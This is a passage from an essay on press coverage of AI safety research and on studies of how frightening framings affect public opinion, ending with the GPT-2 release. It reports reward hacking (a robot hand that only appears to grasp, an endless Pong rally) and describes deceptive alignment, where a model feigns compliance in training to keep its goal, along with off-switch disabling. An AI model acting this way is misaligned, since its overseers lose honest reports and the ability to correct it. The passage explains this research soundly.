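| Scalable oversight | Throw out a lost phone along with the sweet wrappers | People cannot check every decision |
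| Safe exploration | Try a wet mop on an electrical socket | The robot learns by trying things |
| Distributional shift | Use its office methods on a factory floor | Training did not cover the new setting |

Some of these problems are harder to fix than they look. A designer can penalise a robot for breaking a vase but cannot list everything else in the building that it should leave alone. If she penalises any change at all, the robot will have a reason to stop other people from changing things too. She could instead compare the result with what would have happened if the robot had stood still, but standing still is not always safe for a robot carrying a heavy box. Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising a robot for how precisely it could control its surroundings. By that measure, a button that cuts off power to a million homes adds little to the penalty, because it has only two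 settings. The robot might also break a vase now so that it no longer has the power to break it later.

Google announced the paper in a blog post, Olah (2016), *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, which called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". The next day, Engadget's *Google's AI fears are adorably mundane, for now* (2016) listed all five problems and included the paper's example of a robot that has never seen a pet and tries to wash one with soap. The list was accurate, but the article presented simulated practice as a solution to side effects, when the researchers had proposed it for unsafe exploration.

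Other writers found the cleaning robot ridiculous. Gizmodo wondered why the researchers had not chosen "a sentient superintelligence that wants to enslave us". An article from the news site Splinter, now on Jezebel, had the headline *Google scientists are tackling the most dangerous AI out there*, followed by "Roombas having accidents". It summarised the oversight problem as "Robots not adjusting to oversight", which made a shortage of human time sound like a fault in the robot's attitude. Google's summary had also obscured this by saying that a robot should use feedback efficiently because "asking too often would be annoying".

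Android Authority, a site about phones, went to the other extreme, treating the five problems as parts of what Bostrom calls the control problem and warning of "existential catastrophe". Amodei and colleagues had wanted to get away from such scenarios, but they also expected the same problems to matter more as AI became more capable, a point that this writer noticed and the jokes missed. The cleaning robot example made the research easy to understand but also easy to dismiss, even though a robot that covers up a mess has much the same fault as a far more powerful system that hides evidence from its makers.

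### Learning from comparisons

It is difficult to write a score for scrambling an egg, but most people can tell whether somebody has done it well. In June 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used this kind of judgement to train agents. The method of Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, works like this:

1. An agent tries things, more or less at random at first, and the program cuts its attempts into clips one or two seconds long.
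2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one. She can also call it a tie or say that she can't compare them.
3. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns to score clips so that its scores predict her choices.
4. The agent practises to get the highest score from the reward model. Its new attempts provide new clips, and all of these steps continue together.

The third step uses a formula similar to the one behind chess ratings. If the reward model gives clip A a total of *a* points and clip B a total of *b*, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is

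P(A preferred) = eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + eᵇ)

With scores of 3 for A and 1 for B, the predicted chance that she picks A is about 88 percent. If she picks B, training moves the two scores closer together. Because people make mistakes, Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten was random, which lowers the prediction to 84 percent.

The reward model saves human time because people need to judge less than 1 percent of what the agent does. With 700 comparisons, agents controlling simulated robots did nearly as well as agents trained on the real score. Results on Atari video games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. The researchers estimated that about 5,000 comparisons would take five hours and cost $36 at the American minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

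In the most famous result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips and land upright without a predefined score for backflips. It learned from 900 comparisons of its attempts, which people made in less than an hour.

The method does not get rid of reward hacking, because the agent is still maximising a score from a reward model that can be wrong. When the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start of training, one agent playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so its rallies went on and on. Asking for new comparisons throughout training helped to prevent this. The people making the comparisons can be wrong too. In its announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI described a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it.

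This method later became standard in training language models, including the one behind ChatGPT, with people comparing two written answers instead of two video clips. In 2017, researchers used it to train software to control simulated robots and play old video games, and reporters could hardly have known how important it would become.

### The backflip and the apocalypse

The first reports were good. The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017) explained that the algorithm kept people involved during training. A day later The Verge published *This backflipping noodle has a lot to teach us about AI safety*, with an animation of the robot at the top. The article opened by saying that AI would be dangerous because people had not properly explained what they wanted, not because it was "evil or cruel". It compared the method to an eye test, in which the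 optician keeps asking whether the new lens is better or worse. It also quoted Markus Wulfmeier, a roboticist from outside both companies, who pointed out that a programmer could define the goal faster for some simple tasks.

Two details in The Verge's article were misleading. The Verge stressed that the teacher needed no knowledge of programming or AI, but the researchers themselves had made the 900 judgements for the backflip. The evidence that untrained people could teach an agent came from other tasks, where contractors worked from a description of one or two sentences. The article also illustrated the training with Q*bert, the game in which an agent trained by real people never got past the first level.

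Wired reported on the same paper in early July under the headline "Two Giants of AI Team Up to Head Off the Robot Apocalypse". The headline focused on the fear that Dario Amodei, one of the researchers, wanted people to set aside. He told the magazine that the best response to worry was to study the "relatively mundane things" that already went wrong. According to Axios (2017), which summarised Wired's report, he thought this "less scary and a lot saner" than talking about a problem that might exist in 50 years.

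Other sites followed the headline more than the interview. Engadget (2017) began with readers who worried that robots would "revolt and either exterminate or subjugate the entire human race". After the first paragraph, it explained that the problem was instead an AI finding an unwelcome route to its reward. In the headline of Patel's article for Inverse, Google and OpenAI "Tag-Team Against an A.I. Rebellion". The paper described no rebellion, and the agent in its endless Pong rally was doing what its reward model scored highly.

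TechRadar's *Teaching machines not to cheat is the latest project of Google DeepMind* came closer, despite a subheading about "fewer Skynets". "Cheat" describes the result reasonably well but explains it less well, because a cheat knowingly breaks the rules, whereas these agents were guided only by their score.

Metz (2017), *Teaching A.I. Systems to Behave Themselves*, covered the research in the New York Times in August. Metz described learning from rewards as "extreme trial and error" and used OpenAI's boat-racing agent to show how a badly chosen reward could go wrong. He then described attempts to add human guidance, and research at Berkeley on machines that do not disable their off switch. This was probably the best introduction to alignment research in a general newspaper that year. Metz wrote it two months after the paper came out and had room to present the work as part of a field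 instead of a single announcement.

Researchers sometimes used the frightening framing themselves, or at least published under headlines that did. In October 2017 Amodei and Ilya Sutskever wrote an essay for the Wall Street Journal, which the Center for Genetics and Society reposted as *Protecting Against AI's Existential Threat* (2017). The essay began with an OpenAI system beating professional players at the video game Dota 2, then argued for teaching machines to work with people. An editor may well have written the headline. OpenAI's connection with Elon Musk also linked its research to the frightening framing. He was not an author of the preference paper, but several reports named him, and readers already knew him for his warning about summoning a demon.

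That December, Fortune (2017) described tests from DeepMind. The paper, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), contains small grid games in which an agent sees one reward while the researchers keep a second score for whether it behaved as they wanted. Two standard learning algorithms got high visible rewards but failed the tests where that reward left something out. The researchers had expected this, since neither algorithm had any way to deal with the problem. Fortune correctly reported the tests of off switches, side effects and changed conditions. But it called the agents' learning "self-improvement", which could make a reader think of I. J. Good's machine redesigning itself, when these agents were only getting better at a game.

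### Two AIs in a debate

Preference learning works only if people can tell which of two results is better. They can judge a backflip, but they may not be able to judge a complicated plan for defending a computer network. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using a second AI to find flaws in the first one's answer. Two agents answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the one that gave the most true, useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

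In their example, somebody asks where to go on holiday. One agent suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first agent objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to think of the passport herself, because one agent has a reason to mention it.

The proposal depends on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". This is true for some mathematical questions. Suppose an agent says that there are 78,498 prime numbers up to a million, and the judge has no time to count them. The agent must also say how many there are up to 500,000. If it answers 41,538, the upper half must contain the other 36,960. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must also be false, and the opponent picks that half. They keep halving the range until, after about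 20 rounds, a single number is left and the judge checks whether it is prime. A liar will always lose to a good opponent, and the judge only has to subtract and check one number.

Irving and colleagues generalised this with a result from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. A judge whose only ability is to check a proposed answer quickly can settle problems in a class called NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. They called this an analogy because real debaters are not perfect and human judges have biases.

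They also ran a small experiment with handwritten digits. Two agents could see the whole image, and one told the truth about it while the other lied. Each revealed three pixels to the judge, a program that saw nothing else. The judge was right 88.9 percent of the time, compared with 59.4 percent when it saw six random pixels. This supports the claim for digits, where the honest agent can point to a stroke that really exists, but agents arguing about economic policy would have no image to point to.

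MIT Technology Review's *How can we be sure AI will behave?* clearly explained the idea of debate between AI agents and asked three outside researchers about it. Ariel Procaccia of Carnegie Mellon University thought it might put "the cart before the horse", because agents would need a good grasp of human values before they could debate them. This is a fair point about training, but it is less of a problem for safety than it sounds, because an agent can know what people value without caring about it, and the judge of a debate decides which values count. Iyad Rahwan of MIT noted that no one had yet automated argument in ordinary language, an obstacle that language models have since removed.

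Steven Melendez's report for Fast Company, which Low (2018) reposted as *The Reason Data Scientists Think Artificial Intelligence Systems Should Debate Each Other*, gave the correct figures for the digit experiment. It also described a game in which two people argue over whether a hidden picture shows a cat or a dog. The honest player tended to win, so OpenAI's staff usually limited the judge's questions to make the game fairer to the liar. The article's best objection came from Janelle Shane, who writes about AI's mistakes. She wondered whether debate would produce "demagogue algorithms" that win by exploiting people's emotions. This challenges the central claim, because training will produce moving speeches if judges reward them over true ones.

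In December 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a problem with AI debate. A dishonest argument can be so complicated that neither debater can locate the mistake, which leaves the honest one with nothing to point to. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) considered how a developer might use debate to argue that a system is safe. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) is part of the same line of research.

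### A goal acquired in training

Preference learning and debate are ways of giving a machine a better objective. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, asked what happens if the objective is right but the machine learns a different one.

Their simplest example is an agent that earns a point whenever it reaches a door in a maze. Every door in training is red, so an agent that heads for doors scores the same as one that heads for red things. When the designers then put the agent in a maze with blue doors and some red objects, it may skilfully find its way to the red objects. It can still solve mazes, but it is not pursuing the goal the designers intended. Inspecting the reward would not have revealed the problem, because the designers did want the agent to reach doors.

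Hubinger and colleagues were mainly concerned with systems that search possible plans for the one that best meets some goal. Training searches through possible settings of a neural network, and it may produce a network that does its own searching. They called such a network a "mesa-optimizer", from a Greek word for "below". "Outer alignment" means making the training objective match what people want, and "inner alignment" means making the network's own goal match the training objective. Wiener's warning about purposes concerned outer alignment.

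They compared this to evolution, which selects organisms for passing on their genes but produced people, who have goals of their own and sometimes decide not to have children. They meant the comparison only as an illustration and said it would not survive close scrutiny. They also described a worse case, "deceptive alignment", in which a network with a different goal understands what training rewards and behaves accordingly, so that training will not change its goal. This is close to Bostrom's treacherous turn, but with an explanation of how the bad goal might arise.

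In 2019 no experiment supported this argument, and Hubinger and colleagues admitted that the conditions that produce mesa-optimizers were "very poorly understood". In 2021 other researchers found evidence for the simpler part of the argument, that a wrong goal can survive successful training. They trained an agent on a game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. After they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. The experiment did not show that the agent was searching among plans.

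A journalist would have had trouble making a story out of the 2019 paper, which describes no event and no victim, and whose best illustration is a hypothetical red door. Research spread more easily when it came with something to look at, such as the backflip or the boat. The paper on interruptible agents had a big red button, and MIRI (2016) listed "often hyperbolic" coverage of it by BBC News, Newsweek and five other outlets. Reporters could also bring in victims from elsewhere when a paper had none. Melendez opened his article on debate with errors in face recognition and the pedestrian killed by an Uber car, although a debate between two AIs would have been little use in the seconds before that crash.

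The vocabulary also hindered press coverage, partly because of a deliberate choice. Researchers had earlier called these unwanted goal-seekers "optimization daemons". Hubinger and colleagues wanted to replace the term because it made software sound like a person. They were probably right, but their replacement, "mesa-optimizer", was much less suitable for a headline.

The outer problem was easier to connect with everyday life. Quanta Magazine (January 2020) explained it using YouTube, whose recommendations led people from videos about jogging to videos about ultramarathons to keep them watching. The headline, "Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem.", summarizes Wiener well, but no reader would suspect from it that a machine might learn to do something other than what we ask.

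## Did the framing matter?

Critics of headlines about robot uprisings often assumed that the headlines did harm. They charged that frightening portrayals turned the public against AI, that sensational coverage made safety research look foolish, and that talk of extinction drew attention away from people whom software was already hurting. Each charge depends on several premises, some much better supported by evidence than others.

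### What the public feared

Frightening portrayals of AI could have shaped public opinion only if people came across them and worried about AI partly because of them. There is good evidence that people had seen or heard them and were worried, but much less evidence about whether the portrayals caused any of the worry.

*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) reported an online survey of a representative sample of 1,078 people in the UK. The 85 percent who had heard of AI gave their views on eight things it might do, based on Cave and Dihal's four hopes and four fears. In the table, "concerned" and "likely" count only people who chose one of the three most extreme points on a ten-point scale.

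| What AI might do | Had heard this | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the need for people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 48% |
| Make computers more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| Provide smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 42% |
| Make people prefer AI to human company | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| Let people live forever | 19% | 21% | 19% |
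| Become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 18% |
| Make people more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% |

The idea that computers might become "more powerful than us" comes closest to the story of a revolt. Many people knew this idea and many disliked it, but the wording is vague, since a computer can be more powerful than a person without rebelling.

Across the eight ideas, greater familiarity did not go with greater concern. Only a fifth of respondents had heard that people might come to prefer AI to human company, but just as many were concerned about this as about the better-known idea of replacement. People can evidently recognise a prospect they would dislike without having heard of it before. Poorer and less educated respondents were less likely to have heard the "more powerful" idea (39 percent, against 47 percent of the rest). This surprised Cave and colleagues, because tabloids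 often illustrated even harmless stories about AI with the Terminator.

The survey asked people to describe AI to a friend, and 622 answered. A quarter mentioned robots, and some wrote only "scary" or "creepy". But only 14 mentioned fiction, and two of those named *The Terminator*. This is weak evidence against the influence of films, since people may forget where they picked up an idea.

### Correlation and effect

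In *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) looked for that influence more directly. In spring 2020 they surveyed 1,222 Americans about AI in films, television and video games. Only 228 thought that AI could take over the world, and respondents who got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely to think so than the others.

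Nader and colleagues did report a statistically significant link between believing in an AI takeover and finding entertainment realistic about AI. Of the 455 people who considered it realistic, 108 (24 percent) believed in a takeover, compared with 33 of the 175 (19 percent) who considered it unrealistic. On these counts alone, though, a gap this large would turn up by chance about one time in five. The cause could also run the other way, because people who already expect machines to take over are likely to find *The Terminator* more realistic. And the people who thought the portrayals realistic were more optimistic about AI's future, which doesn't fit well with the idea that films had frightened them.

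Interviewing the same people twice helps a little in working out what causes what. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) interviewed 1,205 American adults in March 2020 and again that autumn. How much science fiction people watched did not, by itself, predict any change in their support for AI. But people who followed technology news nearly every day moved about 0.3 points further towards support, on a scale from 0 to 4, than those who rarely followed it. News about AI was more positive than negative, so if it changed people's minds at all, it probably increased their support. People who follow technology news may also have been warming to AI for other reasons.

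In an experiment reported in *From Skynet to Siri*, Obozintsev (2018) gave 176 American students one of four versions of a New York Times article about software that recognises emotions. One version stressed benefits, such as better medical treatment. Another stressed dangers, such as an insurer raising the fees of customers who seemed depressed. A third included both, and the fourth included neither. The version students read made no measurable difference to their fear, their view of AI's safety or their opinions about AI.

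Obozintsev found that students given an article on both the benefits and dangers of AI reported more hope and enthusiasm than those given an article on only one. She suggested that admitting the dangers made the benefits more credible. That is plausible, but she ran about three tests on each of roughly a dozen outcomes, so one or two would probably look significant by chance. The sample was also too small to detect a modest effect, and she did not check that the students had read the article. Whichever version they were given, many wrote things like "Robot apocalypse" when she asked what AI brought to mind. If they already thought of AI that way before the study, one more article was unlikely to change it.

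A larger experiment came closer to testing what newspapers did. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, showed 1,936 American adults a sentence about AI's benefits, a sentence about its dangers, both or neither. The sentence about dangers included the warning that AI "could spell the end of humanity". Some also saw pictures of either ordinary products, such as Amazon's voice assistant, or Skynet's logo, a Terminator and the film villain Ultron.

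On a scale from 0 to 4, average support for AI was 2.59 after the hopeful sentence, 2.41 after the frightening one and 2.50 with no sentence. Of these differences, only the one between the hopeful and frightening sentences was reliable. The film pictures had no effect by themselves, but support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw both the frightening sentence and the pictures. A Terminator picture may therefore have made an alarming article somewhat more alarming, though it probably did little above a calm one.

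These studies measure the effect of a sentence or an article, usually within minutes. No one can measure the effect of decades of robot films on the public in the same way, because almost nobody in Britain or America grew up without them. *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI* (FrameWorks Institute, 2021), a brief for campaigners, lists "robots taking over" stories as one influence on how people think about AI, alongside deeper assumptions about intelligence and humanity. That seems about right. The stories gave people a ready image of AI, but nobody has shown that they made people much more afraid than they would otherwise have been.

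### Complaints from researchers

The charge that sensational coverage damaged safety research is true only if the coverage was silly, scientists or funders thought less of the field because of it, and the field lost money, people or influence as a result.

Much of the coverage was silly, and many researchers resented it. In March 2017 Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher who later criticised the hype around Facebook's chatbots, began a series of blog posts on what he called the "AI misinformation epidemic". He thought public interest in machine learning far exceeded public understanding, and that misinformation had filled the gap. In July 2018 The Guardian took up his complaint in an article headlined "'The discourse is unhinged': how the media gets AI alarmingly wrong". It also quoted the writer Joanne McNeil, who pointed out that journalists earn far too little to produce the careful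 work AI researchers want.

Researchers in medicine made similar complaints. In *Population health AI researchers’ perceptions of the public portrayal of AI*, a 2020 pilot study, nine of ten British interviewees and four of eight Canadians talked about exaggeration in public portrayals of AI. One described a culture of reporting AI as though "it's from the films". The philosopher Margaret Boden, whom Cave and colleagues quote, partly blamed the scientists, some of whose overenthusiastic predictions had excited and sometimes terrified journalists.

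Most of these people did not work on AI safety, so their complaints show annoyance with the press more than damage to that small field. The Future of Life Institute's 2016 web page on myths about advanced AI is more relevant to safety research. It says that many AI researchers roll their eyes at headlines in which Stephen Hawking warns about the rise of robots. It gives the familiar answers to the myths of evil, conscious and humanlike machines, but it also points out that people can support some safety research without believing that disaster is likely, just as they can buy home insurance without believing that their house will burn down.

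The page summarized the research well, but the institute evidently thought it needed such a page because it had a reputation problem. Some opponents did use the films to dismiss the argument. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen connected warnings about technology with Frankenstein and the Terminator. The "silliness heuristic" therefore had some basis in how opponents argued, though Andreessen had money in AI companies and was unlikely to welcome regulation whatever pictures the newspapers used.

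### The open letter and the $10 million

The evidence that the field lost money or support is much weaker, and the events of January 2015 suggest the opposite. After a conference in Puerto Rico, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for more research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial". With it came a long list of research questions, many of them about law, jobs and ordinary software reliability. Hawking and Musk signed the letter, but so did Stuart Russell, the founders of DeepMind, and Yann LeCun, who later argued firmly against fear of the Terminator. Thousands of other people added their signatures afterward.

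The mild letter received mixed coverage. CNET, a technology site, reported that experts had signed a letter "to protect mankind from machines". The BBC's headline said they had pledged to "rein in" AI research, although they had asked for more of it. The Financial Times noted that the letter discussed benefits as well as dangers.

Four days after the letter appeared, Musk announced a $10 million gift for research on keeping AI beneficial. That was more than five times what the two main organisations in the field had spent in 2014. In July the institute awarded about $7 million, partly from the Open Philanthropy Project, to 37 of the nearly 300 teams that had applied. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said the danger of the Terminator scenario was that it distracted from the real issues.

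Publicity clearly helped here, but which kind helped is less clear. Musk had recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter in August 2014, so a popular book probably did more to persuade him than any newspaper. But he also made the remark about summoning a demon, which led to some of the least careful coverage of the period, and researchers who wanted his money and fame could not easily have avoided his metaphors.

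Spending on AI safety roughly doubled in 2015 and perhaps doubled again in 2016, when the press was using Terminator pictures the most. This rules out the strongest criticism of the coverage, that ridicule kept the field from growing. The field might still have grown faster with better press, or it might have lost good students who didn't want to explain their work to their families, though nobody asked those students at the time.

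### The argument that extinction distracts

Critics were calling fears about AI's future a distraction years before ChatGPT. In October 2016 Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo argued in Nature that these fears were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. Lipton told The Guardian in 2018 that policymakers were meeting about robot rights when they should have been talking about discrimination by algorithms. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) also thought stories about superintelligence might distract from more pressing issues. In 2023 a Nature editorial told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

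The argument is that attention, money and officials' time are limited, and that talk of extinction uses up some that would otherwise have gone to present harms. It is uncertain where they would have gone. A newspaper that dropped a story about Hawking might have run one about biased sentencing instead, but given how much coverage came from companies, it might equally have run another about a new phone.

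Some critics add that talk of extinction makes AI sound powerful and so attracts investment, which helps the companies responsible for present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) raises the possibility that investment leads to worry about extinction instead. ChatGPT attracted investors to AI, and the resulting speed of development made more people worry about extinction. The same may be true of the 2010s, when better image recognition attracted investors and alarmed some researchers.

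The usual reply is that a person can care about both. The philosopher Huw Price, who helped launch Cambridge's "Terminator centre", made this reply in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). He also objected that the Nature editorial dismissed a possible catastrophe without considering how small a chance of one would justify precautions. A LessWrong post, *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, goes further, arguing that worries about AI tend to rise together.

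### Testing the distraction argument

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect of framing in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either extinction, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read none. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines like those in the New York Times.

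If extinction distracts, then people who have just read about it should rate immediate harms as less serious than the control group does. These were the differences, with the probability of a gap at least that large if the headlines had no effect, after a correction for the number of tests:

| Experiment | Rating of immediate harms | Effect of extinction headlines | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
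| 1 | AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| 2 | Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| 2 | Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| 3 | AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| 3 | AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| 3 | Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| 3 | Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.07 | 0.71 |

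Only one of the seven differences is negative. Its p-value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the difference did not reappear in the third and largest experiment. The clearest result came from the first experiment, where reading about extinction made people slightly more worried about immediate harms, as one would expect from the LessWrong post. People in every group of the third experiment thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

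This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction do not make readers indifferent to bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about attention in general, because participants can give every danger a high rating, while newspapers have limited space and parliamentary committees have limited time. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" coming at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the result for individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation.

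Readers before 2020 also differed from the participants of 2024, most of whom had probably heard a lot about chatbots, deepfakes and threatened jobs. Somebody who read Hawking's warning in 2014 had probably never heard of a biased algorithm, so the warning had little concern about bias to displace. An experiment in 2024 can't test another effect the warning might have had, which is to fix readers' first impression of what "AI risk" meant and make it harder for them to see a story like ProPublica's as part of the same subject.

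The famous warnings about extinction in 2014 and 2015 do not seem to have crowded out coverage of present harms. "Machine Bias" appeared in 2016, and the share of American newspaper articles on AI that touched on ethics more than tripled between 2017 and 2018. The grants that Musk funded included projects on AI's economic effects, on autonomous weapons and on getting machines to explain their decisions, so some of the money that came from fear of superintelligence went to more immediate problems. Present harms might have received even more attention without the warnings, but it is hard to find a case where they lost any.

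### From stories to policy

Officials sometimes take their ideas from stories. In February 2017 the European Parliament passed a resolution on robotics whose opening lines mention Frankenstein's monster, the Golem and Karel Čapek's robots. The resolution asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for damage they caused. Lipton probably had this kind of discussion in mind. The next year, more than 150 experts objected in an open letter, saying that science fiction and sensational press announcements had distorted the proposal's idea of a robot. The proposal went no further, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 does not make robots persons.

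The resolution is a better example of harm from bad framing than most of the newspaper stories, because the proposal could have let manufacturers avoid liability. But it came from the image of the humanlike robot rather than fear of extinction. In Britain, a House of Lords committee concluded in 2018 that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality", so at least some politicians were sceptical of the stories.

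Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, argue that stories about AI can limit the policies people consider. They compare three texts. MIRI's account of the danger from superintelligence leads to proposals for international control and an "off switch". Andreessen's manifesto treats almost any regulation as an obstacle. The research philosophy of DAIR, an institute founded by Timnit Gebru, calls for communities to be able to refuse harmful systems. Oldenburg and Papyshev think all three camps tend to present the future as more settled than it is. Some critics of present harms, for example, come close to saying that reform is useless.

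Three manifestos can show what their writers wanted, but not what governments did with them. In their background section, Oldenburg and Papyshev credit the critics of present harms with influencing the AI Act, which counts against the distraction argument.

Campaigners have a more practical complaint, that warning of extinction doesn't win over the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that the public responds more to threats to jobs, relationships and mental health. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, find exponential growth hard to grasp and don't connect the end of humanity with their own lives. If they are right, extinction was a poor way to win public support for safety research, but it is also unlikely to have drawn much public attention away from anything else. A few officials and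 donors could still have reacted very differently.

### "Too dangerous to release"

All three charges came up again on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program trained on about eight million web pages to predict the next word. Given an opening sentence, it could continue for several paragraphs in fairly convincing English. OpenAI published a technical paper and a version about a twelfth of the size, but held back the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications", such as misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated spam and abuse.

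These are all examples of misuse by people. OpenAI did not suggest that GPT-2 might escape or act on its own. The Guardian's headline was reasonably careful: "New AI fake text generator may be too dangerous to release, say creators". The British tabloid Metro wrote that OpenAI had built an AI so powerful that it "must be kept locked up for the good of humanity", which made a text generator sound like something dangerous that had to be confined. Metro also described OpenAI as Musk's, although he had left its board a year earlier.

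Many researchers were annoyed with OpenAI as well as the press. Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine learning research at the chip company Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and preventing others from checking its results. Lipton argued in a post entitled "OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues" that GPT-2 was a natural next step in work that many laboratories were doing. Critics also noticed that OpenAI had let journalists try the model before most researchers could.

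The suspicion that OpenAI wanted publicity is reasonable. Holding a model back made a far better story than releasing it, and a month later OpenAI set up a company that could take money from investors. But OpenAI had already written in its April 2018 charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce what it published. The policy therefore came before the headlines, though some people at OpenAI may still have welcomed them.

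OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November 2019. By then two students from Brown University had built their own copy with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its partners had found that people often considered the model's articles credible, and that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda.

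Delaying the full GPT-2 model by nine months probably prevented very little harm, but it had little downside and gave researchers time to study misuse before the release. The delay did more damage to OpenAI's credibility, because sceptics still cite GPT-2 as a false alarm. The specific danger OpenAI had described arrived later, with better models. In May 2023 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, identified 49 sites that appeared to be almost entirely AI-written.
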